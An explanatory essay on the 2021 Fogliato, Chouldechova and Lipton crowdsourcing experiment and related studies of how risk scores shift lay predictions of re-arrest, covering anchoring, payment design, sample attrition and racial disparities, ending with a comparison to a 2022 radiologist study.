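# Chouldechova, Fogliato and Lipton's crowdsourcing study of how risk scores change human predictions of re-arrest

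## Lay predictions of re-arrest before 2021

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) studied how a statistical estimate of an offender's risk changes lay people's predictions. Participants moved their own probability estimates substantially towards the statistical estimate, but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions of whether the person would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction first ended up closer to the statistical estimate than those who saw it from the start. All three researchers were then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Alexandra Chouldechova had published a paper on bias in re-arrest predictions in 2017.

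The experiment followed a few studies with the same basic design. Researchers paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to read short descriptions of real defendants, called vignettes, and predict who would be re-arrested. The researchers already knew the outcomes, so they could score the predictions.

### Risk tools and the people who read them

A risk tool is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, and its output for one person is a risk score. American courts use these tools at several stages, and *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two of them. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial, often in exchange for a deposit of money, and the score estimates the chance that the defendant will miss the court date or be arrested again before trial. At sentencing,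 the score estimates the chance that a convicted person will re-offend.

Most of the lay studies involve one tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Equivant owns it and keeps the model private. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders since 1998. It uses answers to 137 questions, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs, to produce a score from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES*, scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. COMPAS became the usual test case after the news organisation ProPublica published a 2016 analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its best-known finding, as reported in *Algorithmic fairness*, was that among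 defendants who did not re-offend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher-risk.

In all these settings a person makes the decision, so the tool's effect depends on how that person uses the score as well as on how accurate it is. A judge who ignores the score will decide as she would have without it, even if it is very accurate. Another judge might raise her own estimate when the score is higher than she expected but leave it unchanged when the score is lower. More people would then go to jail, although the tool's accuracy would be the same.

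Some disagreements between the studies arise because they use different measures of performance. The base rate is the share of people in a dataset whom police re-arrested. If it is 11%, a participant who answers "no" to every vignette will be right 89% of the time without distinguishing between defendants. AUC avoids this problem by measuring only how well the scores rank people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. If two re-arrested people have scores of 70% and 40%, and two others have scores of 50% and 20%, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Calibration measures whether the scores match the actual rates of re-arrest, so of a hundred people with a score of 60%, about sixty should be re-arrested. A tool that gave everyone the base rate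 as their score would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank them.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards a number they saw earlier. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African nations in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. Unlike the wheel, a risk score carries some information, so a person who moves towards it may only be taking sensible advice. An experimenter looking for anchoring has to separate the two.

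### Crowdworkers against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared the predictions of 400 Mechanical Turk workers with those of COMPAS on 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. Each worker read 50 vignettes giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile record. After each vignette, the worker predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, then learnt whether the prediction was right. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also found that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions nearly matched COMPAS. This partly explains the first result, since the vignettes included both facts.

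When many workers' answers to each vignette were pooled, they were right 67.0% of the time (66.5% in a version that also gave the defendant's race), compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. The average worker alone was right 62% of the time. Green and Chen pointed out that the claim of equal accuracy holds only for the pooled answers, and Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods*, used the same data to question the claim. Because a judge decides alone, the 62% figure is the fairer comparison, though it is still only about three points below COMPAS.

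A larger challenge came from Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They suspected that the original design had flattered the workers, and they repeated it with 645 new ones. Only some of these, chosen at random, got feedback after each answer. The researchers also added datasets with lower base rates, and for some defendants they wrote longer vignettes with ten further risk factors, such as employment and drinking. Workers gave a probability on a 30-point scale that left out exactly 50%, so that Lin and colleagues could read anything above the midpoint as a yes. The accuracy figures for the Broward County defendants were these:

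| Outcome predicted | Base rate | Workers with feedback | Workers without feedback | COMPAS | Answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any re-arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Re-arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Fogliato and colleagues cite this work as showing that people do much worse than the tool when feedback is removed, the base rate is lower or performance is measured by AUC instead of accuracy. However, removing feedback lowered workers' accuracy by only two points on the original data. The larger effect was in data where re-arrest was rare, where workers without feedback were far less accurate than someone who always predicts no re-arrest. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told every worker the base rate, but only those who also saw outcomes lowered their guesses enough. COMPAS was only as accurate as always predicting no re-arrest,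 which is a good reason not to rely on accuracy when re-arrest is rare.

Workers without feedback ranked defendants less accurately than the established tools did. With short vignettes, they did about as well as a simple statistical model given the same facts. With longer vignettes, the model did better than the workers because it could use the extra facts, while the workers did about as well as they had without them. In one dataset of people on probation, the half whom workers rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, when a random half would contain 50%. The corresponding half contained 74% for the tool in use there, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, and 80% for the researchers' own model.

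Lin and colleagues had argued that a judge may never find out what became of the people she released or sentenced. Farid replied in Scientific American that Lin and colleagues had taken the feedback too literally, because judges and probation officers build up knowledge of people over years. Experiments on crowdworkers cannot settle how much judges learn on the job.

### What people do with a score in front of them

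In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen moved from comparing people with risk tools to testing how seeing a score affects a person's prediction. They built their own risk tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants released before trial, 29.8% of whom missed court or were re-arrested. The tool was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of tools in use. Each of 554 crowdworkers then estimated the risk for 25 defendants, in steps of ten percentage points. Some saw only the vignette, while others also saw the score.

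Green and Chen marked each estimate as 1 minus the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. A confident right answer gets close to 1, and an answer of 50% always gets 0.75. Workers without the risk score averaged 0.756, those with it 0.786, and the tool 0.807, so workers who had the score would have done better by copying it. Answering 30% for every defendant would have averaged about 0.79, slightly more than the workers with the score, if the defendants in the experiment had the same 29.8% base rate as the full set.

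Green and Chen measured the score's influence by dividing the difference between the aided and unaided estimates by the difference between the score and the unaided estimate. If unaided workers average 30% for a defendant, aided workers average 42% and the score is 50%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. Overall, the influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgment. Race made no difference when the score was lower than the unaided estimate, but when it was higher, the influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Green and Chen called this pattern "disparate interactions".

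The effect is modest in percentage points. When the score was above the unaided estimate, it raised that estimate by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was statistically significant when Green and Chen compared single predictions, but not when they compared defendants. Part of the pattern may come from double counting, because workers raised their estimates for people with many prior convictions, which the tool's score already reflected and which were more common among the Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce the racial difference in 2021.

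Later in 2019, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen assigned 1,156 crowdworkers to six versions of the bail task: the vignette alone, the vignette with the score, the score already filled in as the answer, the score with an explanation, the score followed by feedback on the outcome, and a version in which workers answered first, then saw the score and answered again. Answering first produced the highest average mark, 0.782 against 0.774 for seeing the score with the vignette, and the smallest racial disparities. A parallel experiment on loans gave much the same order of results.

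Workers who answered before seeing the risk score for each case already averaged 0.772 on their first answers, well above the 0.750 of workers who never saw a score. Green and Chen think that scores on earlier cases had trained them. Most of their advantage over unaided workers was therefore in place before the score for the case appeared, and their gain over the ordinary presentation was tiny. This makes the result weak evidence that answering first reduces anchoring on the score.

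Feedback had improved predictions in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, but it made them worse here. After seeing the first outcome, workers began to answer 0% or 100% much more often. The results need not conflict, because making an answer more extreme doesn't change its score when the researcher counts only which side of 50% it falls on, whereas a squared penalty is large for an extreme answer that turns out wrong.

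Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, showed people a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability. Their 103 participants, recruited on the platform Prolific, read 50 of Dressel and Farid's cases and answered yes or no to whether the defendant would re-offend. They then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answers. The program was a model the researchers had trained on the Broward County data, not COMPAS. People changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), 340 of them to match the program's prediction, and accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. In further experiments, people followed the program more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they received feedback on outcomes or were paid for correct answers.

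People changed their answers from yes to no twice as often as from no to yes, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that advice to expect no crime is more persuasive. But their counts suggest that people simply had more opportunities to change from yes to no. Before seeing the advice, people had answered yes when the program predicted no 1,149 times, and no when it predicted yes only 309 times. After the advice, the first kind of disagreement fell by 18% and the second by 26%.

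Fogliato and colleagues also count an experiment by Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) among the few earlier tests of anchoring with risk tools. In the first part, 225 Mechanical Turk workers judged 40 Broward County defendants with the vignette alone, with the COMPAS score added, or with the score and a warning about possible bias against minorities. Accuracy was 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% respectively, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The second part changed the score but not when it appeared. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within the limits of 0 and 10. The first group's own ratings averaged 3.88 and the second's 5.96.

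Vaccaro and Waldo called this anchoring. People failed to correct wrong scores, which is a problem for anyone relying on human oversight. But the workers had no reason to think the scores were false, and someone who treated them as honest advice would have changed their predictions in the same way.

### What the designs left open

The studies seem to contradict each other about how much people listen to a risk tool, which may be because they asked for different kinds of answer. Green and Chen's workers estimated probabilities and gave the score more weight than their own view, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants answered yes or no and changed about one answer in thirteen. A person who goes from 20% to 40% after seeing a score of 50% has closed two thirds of the gap, but may have answered no both times if asked for a yes or no. Lin and colleagues had related the two kinds of answer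 by assuming that people say yes above 50%, but nobody had checked whether crowdworkers do.

The studies also showed the score at different times. Green and Chen's first experiment showed it with the vignette, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed it after participants had given a first answer. If anchoring occurs, people's final predictions should be closer to the score when it appears with the vignette. Green and Chen's second paper compared the two arrangements but did not separate the effect of timing from that of training.

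Participants' effort is also hard to judge. Several teams reported how long the whole survey took, and Fogliato and colleagues estimate from these times that a single prediction may have taken less than 15 seconds on average. But we can't tell from a total whether someone read each case steadily or rushed through them all and took a long break. Accuracy is a poor measure of effort because even careful people are often wrong on this task.

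Finally, predicting re-arrest is different from deciding whether to jail someone. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately asked for predictions, because laypeople differ in how harshly they think the law should treat offenders, and their answers about jail would have reflected those attitudes too. A judge has to make the jail decision. She may accept a risk score of 30% and still jail the person because the crime was grave, or accept a score of 60% and release the person.

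## How the 2021 experiment was run

Fogliato and colleagues asked every participant for both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction, so they could compare the two answers from the same person about the same case. They also varied when participants saw the risk score. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in October 2021.

### The Pennsylvania data and the risk tool

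The cases came from a private dataset that the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing gave the researchers. It covers people sentenced in the state's criminal courts and records whether police re-arrested them within three years of leaving prison or starting community supervision. The researchers kept only people recorded as Black or white, which left 117,464, about 65% of them white. Police re-arrested 41.9% of the group overall, 51% of the Black offenders and 37.1% of the white offenders.

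The researchers trained their risk tool on 70% of the records and kept the rest for testing. The survey used the records of 3,523 people drawn from this test set, so participants judged only cases that had not been used to train the tool. The sample had the same mix of race, sex, age and re-arrest as the full test set. The people in it were 31 years old and had 3.8 earlier arrests on average, and 79% were men.

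The researchers tried four kinds of statistical model, using age, sex, race, current charge and criminal record. All four had an accuracy of about 66% and an AUC of about 0.70, similar to COMPAS. Always predicting no re-arrest would have been 58% accurate. The researchers chose the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights on its inputs and drops inputs that add little. It was the simplest of the models that were well calibrated for both racial groups. With a cut-off of 50%, it predicted re-arrest for about 30% of people, well below the 42% whom police re-arrested.

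The researchers included race as an input because every model they tried without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black offenders. A model without race gives the same score to Black and white people who match on everything else. If police re-arrest the Black people more often, that score will be too high for the white people and too low for the Black people. The researchers also wanted to test whether participants used the score differently for Black and white offenders, and a miscalibrated tool would have confounded that test.

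The models were well calibrated, but their error rates differed by race. Among people whom police did not re-arrest, the models wrongly predicted re-arrest for about 35% of Black offenders and 13% of white offenders. Among those whom police did re-arrest, they failed to predict it for about 35% of Black offenders and 67% of white offenders. Such differences are expected when two groups have different base rates of re-arrest.

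Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that re-arrest may be a racially biased measure of offending, which is a strong objection to using such tools in court. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black person will be more likely to be re-arrested than a white person who commits the same number of crimes. A tool could then predict re-arrest without bias and still overstate the Black person's offending. They answer that re-arrest was the right target for the tool because participants had to predict re-arrest. That is a good defence of the experiment, but it wouldn't help a court that wants to know who will commit crimes.

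### One participant's forty cases

Participants began with instructions and a sample case. The instructions gave the base rate of 42% and explained, with a graph, that the tool was well calibrated. Each vignette then listed an offender's race, sex, age, current charge, number of earlier arrests and charges, number of juvenile arrests, and types of earlier charges. The tool also used counts of past arrests for particular crimes, which the researchers left out of the vignettes to keep them short. These counts gave the tool little advantage, because models trained only on the facts in the vignettes were almost as accurate. Judges usually have information about an offender that the tool lacks, but the participants had none.

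Participants answered the same two questions about every case. The first was how likely the offender was to be re-arrested within three years. Their answer, given on a slider from 0% to 100%, is the risk estimate. The second was whether they thought the offender was re-arrested, and their answer is the yes-no prediction.

Participants saw no risk score for the first 14 cases. After each one, they learnt whether police had re-arrested the offender, in green text if their yes-no prediction was right and in red if it was wrong. The researchers hoped this would make people comfortable with the task and stop them ignoring the base rate, as many of Lin and colleagues' workers had done without feedback.

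For the next 25 cases, participants saw the score but no longer got feedback. The score-first group saw the vignette and the score on the same screen and answered both questions once. The score-after group answered both questions from the vignette alone, then saw the score next to a reminder of their answers and answered both again. A computer assigned people to the groups at random, but gave whichever group was smaller a two-thirds chance of getting the next person to keep the sizes close.

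In the fortieth case, everyone saw the vignette and the score together so that the researchers could test whether the two groups would still differ when the presentation was the same. They found no substantial difference and left this case out of their discussion.

Participants saw the tool's probability of re-arrest but not a yes-no prediction, which the researchers worked out using a 50% cut-off. Someone who saw a score of 45% had to realise that it counted as a "no", and could easily have read it as a warning because it was above the base rate. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had shown their participants the yes-no prediction directly, so the two studies' rates of agreement with the tool are not strictly comparable.

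Each participant in the score-first group gave 40 pairs of answers and each in the score-after group gave 65, for a total of 28,015 pairs. In most of their statistical tests, the researchers treated these pairs as independent. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so this assumption makes differences look more certain than they are. However, the researchers set a strict standard before the experiment, counting a difference as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than once in a thousand times.

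### How the bonus worked

Everyone who finished received $1.50, plus a bonus of up to $5, or $0.20 for each of the 25 cases with a score. The bonus depended on the participant's risk estimate for 13 cases chosen at random and on their yes-no prediction for the other 12. Participants did not know which cases were which. In the score-after group, only the second answers counted toward the bonus, but the researchers did not tell participants this because they wanted equal effort on both answers.

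The payment for risk estimates used the Brier score, the same squared gap by which Green and Chen had marked their workers' estimates. The participant received $0.20 times 1 minus that gap. The instructions gave the example of someone who answers 30% and "no":

| What happened | Paid for the estimate of 30% | Paid for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| No re-arrest | $0.20 × (1 − 0.3²) ≈ $0.18 | $0.20 |
| Re-arrest | $0.20 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ $0.10 | $0 |

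A participant who wants to earn the most should answer "yes" only when she thinks the chance of re-arrest is above 50%. If she puts the chance at *p*, "yes" earns 20*p* cents on average and "no" earns 20(1 − *p*) cents. At 40%, for example, "yes" earns 8 cents on average and "no" earns 12.

She also maximizes her average payment by giving her true probability as her risk estimate. If she believes the probability is *p* but answers *r*, her average payment is 20 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²] cents, which is highest when *r* equals *p*. An answer ten percentage points away from her real belief costs her only a fifth of a cent on average, or less than three cents if she does it in all 13 cases. By comparison, answering "yes" when she believes the probability is 40% costs her four cents on average in a single case.

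The bonus did little to reward careful judgment over repeating the base rate. A participant who answered 42% and "no" in all 25 cases could expect a bonus of about $3.36, and the average bonus was $3.37.

### Research on paying for predictions

Few papers on experiments of this kind explain the payments so fully. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with help from AI. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, and when they paid for performance, they usually based the payment on accuracy. Only 12 of the papers discussed what effect the incentives may have had, and the few studies that deliberately varied the payments got mixed results.

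The Brier payment rewards honesty only for people who care about their average earnings and not about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes an event has a 75% chance. With the payment scaled to a maximum of 20 cents, an honest answer pays 18.75 cents if the event happens and 8.75 cents if it doesn't, an average of 16.25. An answer of 50% pays 15 cents for certain, which a sufficiently cautious person will prefer. I expect caution to matter little with sums this small, repeated over 13 cases, but it would push risk estimates towards 50%.

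The yes-no payment does not have this weakness. Liu and Saona found that, for a standard model of risk aversion, a payment that keeps people honest however cautious they are essentially has to be a fixed higher amount if the outcome they say is more likely happens and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. The 2021 payment for yes-no predictions had this form, with 20 cents for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. A cautious participant should therefore still switch from "no" to "yes" at a 50% chance of re-arrest.

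Paying for two related answers can also tempt people to hedge, choosing one answer to protect themselves in case the other is wrong. Pęski and Stewart (2025) note in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* that paying for only one of the two, picked at random, removes this temptation. The 2021 experiment did this within each case. They also cite an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson with a related payment rule, in which people stated more accurate beliefs when told simply that honesty paid best than when shown the payment details. The 2021 instructions told participants that honesty paid best and also gave the payment details.

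Paying people in a way that rewards honest answers may not make those answers more accurate. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared two such payment methods with simply asking people for their beliefs. The payment methods took more time and effort and did not clearly improve accuracy. One of them, a lottery version of the Brier payment, led to larger errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy raised unaided raters' accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and did not reduce over-reliance among raters with AI help. The 2021 team's pilot, which paid everyone a flat $10, gave mostly the same results as the main experiment.

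The wording of a question can shift answers too. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) asked people how likely they were to come first in a group of four. They gave themselves a 38% chance on average when they divided their answer between "first" and "not first", but 22% when they divided it among all four ranks, although the payment rule was the same. Zihlmann suggests that people mix their real belief with an even split between the options. The 2021 question had two possible outcomes, so the even split was 50%. Someone who believed 30% and gave the even split a weight of one fifth would have answered 34%.

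Both this mixing and caution about risk move an estimate towards 50% but not past it, so neither can explain why someone would estimate the risk at 35% and then answer "yes".

The bonus also did not reward people for thinking for themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that the usual payment for a correct final answer is the same whether a person worked it out or copied the AI. In the 2021 experiment, copying was a sensible way to earn money because the tool was calibrated and used everything in the vignette. A participant who moved towards the score may have been persuaded by it or trying to earn more.

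### Who remained in the sample

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepting only workers in the United States who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 90%. Of the 1,438 who tried the survey, about 900 failed an attention check. The researchers also rejected fewer than ten people for answering at least one case in under a second. This left 531 participants, 260 in the score-first group and 271 in the score-after group.

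Each attention check looked like an ordinary vignette, but a sentence in the middle stated whether the offender had been re-arrested. Anyone whose yes-no prediction contradicted that sentence had to stop and could not try again. The first part of the survey had one check and the second had two, but the first 30 people to finish saw only two in total.

Someone answering at random had a one in eight chance of passing all three checks. If all 900 people who failed were answering at random, roughly 130 others doing the same would have passed, about a quarter of the final sample. The real number is probably lower, since some of those who failed must have been reading normally and missed one sentence.

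Losing almost two thirds of the people who started also changes who the results describe. Those who remained were probably more patient and careful with text than the average worker on the platform, and they may have paid more attention to the score. Two of the checks came after the groups had separated, which weakens the comparison between them. The score-after group had twice as many screens to get through in that part, so boredom could have removed different kinds of people from each group. The similar final sizes are mildly reassuring, but Fogliato and colleagues do not report how many people failed in each group.

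### A mistake in the order of the cases

The researchers ran the survey in batches. In the first, 213 participants saw randomly chosen cases. For later batches, the researchers chose each person's 25 cases so that the tool's yes-no prediction was right for 16 or 17 of them, close to its usual accuracy. Because of a glitch, the 188 participants in the second batch saw all the cases the tool got right before any it got wrong. The last 130 participants saw theirs in random order.

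A run of correct predictions might have led people to trust the tool too much. The researchers kept the affected participants' data for three reasons. These participants were split fairly evenly, with 89 in the score-first group and 99 in the score-after group. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had found that the order of cases did not affect how much people relied on a tool, even with feedback. And a preliminary analysis showed no sign that the glitch had affected the two groups differently.

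A simpler reason to expect little harm from the glitch is that participants received no feedback in this part, so they could not tell that the tool was doing well. Those affected by the glitch reported trusting the tool about as often as those in the last batch (80.3% against 81.5%), and their risk estimates were about as far from the score as the last batch's. Their AUC was lower, at 0.586 against 0.622. The batches ran at different times, so this gap could reflect different people as well as the different order. The comparison between the score-first and score-after groups is safer because every batch contained both.

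## How the risk score changed participants' predictions

### Large changes in estimates, few in yes-no predictions

The score-after group answered each case before and after seeing the risk score, so Fogliato and colleagues could measure how far each person moved. They applied Green and Chen's measure of influence to one person's two answers:

influence = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (risk score − first estimate)

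If someone first answers 60%, sees a score of 40% and revises her estimate to 52%, she has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the score, so the influence is 40%. The influence is 0% if she keeps her first estimate and 100% if she copies the score. The researchers left out cases where the first estimate was within five points of the score, since dividing by a small gap gives erratic results.

Influence averaged 37%, and the average distance between participants' estimates and the score fell from 18.8 to 13.3 percentage points. Green and Chen's 2019 figure of 61% is not directly comparable, because they compared people who saw the score with other people who did not.

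Participants used the score in very different ways. Of the 271 in this group, 17 always copied it, 19 never revised an estimate and 29 always averaged the score with their first estimate. The score's influence averaged 42% among those who said they trusted the tool and 25% among the rest.

Influence was also higher when the score was above the first estimate (45%) than when it was below (33%). This doesn't necessarily mean that participants were readier to raise an estimate than to lower it. When the score was below their first estimate, they started further from the score (21.6 points, against 14.1 when it was above) and revised their estimates by slightly more points (7.9 against 6.7).

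Participants changed their yes-no predictions in only 10.2% of cases, and agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. The rise was small partly because nearly a third of the changes were from agreeing with the tool's yes-no prediction to disagreeing with it. Participants switched about half the time (49.8%) when they had said no and the tool predicted re-arrest, but only 14.8% of the time when they had said yes and the tool predicted no re-arrest.

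These rates imply that the first kind of disagreement occurred in about 4% of all cases and the second in about 35%. Participants predicted far more re-arrests than the tool did, and seeing the score did little to change that. Across both groups, participants who had the score predicted re-arrest in 58% of cases. The tool predicted it in 29.5%, and police re-arrested the person in 42%.

Participants never saw the tool's yes-no prediction, so some may have misread scores just below 50% as a yes. Such misreading cannot fully explain the 303 changes from no to yes, because in nearly half of them the score was lower than the participant's own first estimate.

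Participants also overestimated how often they had revised their yes-no predictions. On average, they reported doing so in 34% of cases, more than three times the true rate.

The accuracy of participants' yes-no predictions rose from 56.7% to 57.6% when they saw the risk score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool's accuracy was 66.3%, and answering no every time would have been right 58% of the time. Participants' risk estimates improved a little more. Their AUC, which measures how well the estimates rank offenders by risk, rose from 0.601 to 0.629, compared with 0.701 for the tool.

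About 31% of all participants were more accurate than the tool on the 25 cases where they saw a score, but luck accounts for much of this. If everyone had a true accuracy of 57.5%, roughly 10% to 20% would get more cases right than a tool that got 16 or 17 of the 25.

### Answering yes to a risk below 50%

The bonus favoured predicting re-arrest only when participants put the risk above 50%. Yet they predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases they rated below 50%, and no re-arrest in 9% of those they rated above 50%. They predicted re-arrest 44% of the time when they put the risk between 40% and 49%, and 76% of the time when they put it at exactly 50%.

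Only 172 of the 531 participants (32.4%) always followed the 50% rule, although 56% followed it in at least nine cases out of ten. Most of the others had no consistent cut-off. They might answer yes at 35% for one offender and no at 45% for another. The pattern was much the same when they had no risk score, so the score did not cause it.

This is a problem for researchers who ask only for probabilities and work out the yes-no answers themselves, as Lin and colleagues had done. Fogliato and colleagues tried this on their own data, leaving out estimates of exactly 50%:

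| Measure | Participants' actual yes-no predictions | Predictions inferred from their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| False positives (share of people not re-arrested whom participants predicted would be) | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| False negatives (share of people re-arrested whom participants predicted would not be) | 32.0% | 40.4% |

Accuracy barely differs, but the inferred predictions greatly understate how often participants wrongly predicted re-arrest. That error rate matters more than accuracy in a study of who might wrongly go to jail.

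The researchers offer four explanations for the mismatches. Participants may have been poor with numbers and failed to see that the bonus favoured a 50% cut-off. Their estimates may have expressed something other than a frequency, for example because they thought it worse to miss a future re-arrest than to raise a false alarm. They may have been careless, since mismatches were more common among the fastest answers. Finally, they may have misunderstood the slider, though the researchers think this unlikely because sliders are common in surveys and the instructions were clear.

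Carelessness probably contributed, but people clicking yes or no at random would produce mismatches at similar rates on both sides of 50%, and the actual rates were 26% and 9%. A greater fear of missing a re-arrest would explain this imbalance, but someone who consistently weighed the two errors that way should have had a steady cut-off below 50%, which most participants lacked. Several of these causes probably acted together.

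### Seeing the score first

The score-first group's estimates were an average of 16.1 points from the risk score, compared with 13.3 points for the score-after group's revised estimates. Anchoring would have left the score-first group closer to the score. Both groups' yes-no predictions matched the tool's in 65.4% of cases and were almost equally accurate. Dropping answers that took less than three, five or ten seconds did not change the conclusion.

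The score still influenced people in the score-first group. Their predictions ended up 16.1 points from it, while the other group's first estimates, made without the score, were 18.8 points away. The experiment did not find that seeing the score early gave it any extra influence.

Vaccaro and Waldo's 2019 report of anchoring does not contradict this. They varied the score itself, so their result shows only that the score changed people's predictions. Fogliato and colleagues kept the score the same and varied when people saw it. Someone who treats the score purely as information should reach the same final estimate whenever they see it, so a difference between the groups is better evidence of a bias.

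The pilot result was in the same direction. Its 50 participants, 24 of them in the score-first group, chose from ten-point ranges such as 11–20%. Their predictions were an average of 12 points from the score in the score-first group and 9 in the score-after group. However, yes-no predictions differed from the tool's less often in the score-first group (27% against 32%), which is consistent with anchoring.

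Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people wanted to show they were thinking for themselves. People in the score-after group had already done so with their first answer and could comfortably accept the score, while those in the score-first group may have moved away from it to avoid looking as if they had copied it. The two groups reported similar trust in the tool, at 79.3% in the score-after group and 76.5% in the score-first group. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that people who answered first came to trust the score more because they noticed how close it was to their own view.

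A simpler explanation, which the researchers do not discuss, is that asking people to answer again may prompt them to revise. The score-first group was not asked to reconsider anything, but the score-after group had to answer both questions a second time, with their first answers and the score in front of them. Many people would assume that the experimenter expected them to use the new number. Seeing both numbers also made it easy to pick one in between, as the 29 people who always averaged did.

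Participants' own reports fit this account. The score-after group said they had revised their estimates because of the score in 59% of cases, compared with 36% in the score-first group. Researchers could test this directly by showing a third group the vignette and score together, collecting their answers, and then asking them to answer again with everything still on the screen. If their second estimates moved closer to the score, the request to revise would be at least part of the cause.

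Fogliato and colleagues also did not confirm the racial difference that Green and Chen had reported. They found no significant difference by race in individual revisions, or in the gap between average estimates made with and without the score for the same offender.

Racial differences in the predictions were large. When participants saw the score, they predicted re-arrest for 70% of Black offenders and 52% of white offenders. The actual rates in the full data were 51% and 37%. Among people who were not re-arrested, participants wrongly predicted re-arrest for 61% of Black offenders and 47% of white offenders.

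### How much the repeated answers matter

The researchers treated each participant's 25 final answers as independent, so their tests overstate the precision of the comparison between the groups. The usual correction multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between any two answers from the same person.

The table below shows an illustrative calculation for the 2.8-point difference between the two groups. The standard deviation of distances from the score (15 points) and the three values of *ρ* are assumptions, not results from the study.

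| Assumed correlation | Equivalent number of independent answers | Standard error of the difference | Size of the difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,275 | 0.26 points | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 2,289 | 0.63 points | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1,021 | 0.94 points | 3.0 |

A difference has to be at least about 3.3 standard errors to meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.001. On these assumptions, the result would meet that threshold if the correlation was below about 0.4. The difference is therefore probably real, and the pilot makes that more likely, but it is much less certain than one would expect from 13,275 answers.

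The correction matters more for the finding that yes-no agreement was equal. With a correlation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error around that zero difference would be about four points either way, so a modest anchoring effect on yes-no predictions could have gone unnoticed.

### The opposite result among radiologists

A year later, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the same two arrangements among 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray, and eight made their own diagnoses before seeing them.

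This time radiologists agreed with the AI more when they saw its predictions from the start, on 91% of findings compared with 89%. The gap looks small because most findings were absent, and both the AI and the radiologists usually marked them as absent. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it.

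The best evidence comes from how the AI displayed its predictions. It showed a probability for every finding but added a red triangle only at 60% or above. Findings just below and just above 60% should look similar on the X-ray, so the triangle probably caused any sudden jump in how often radiologists reported them. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's predictions before answering and 11 for those who answered first.

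Radiologists who had answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, which is about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. In the 2021 experiment, the published rates imply that participants switched to match the tool in about 18% of the cases where their yes-no prediction differed from the tool's.

| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 531 crowdworkers (260 score-first, 271 score-after) | 19 radiologists (11 AI-first, 8 answer-first) |
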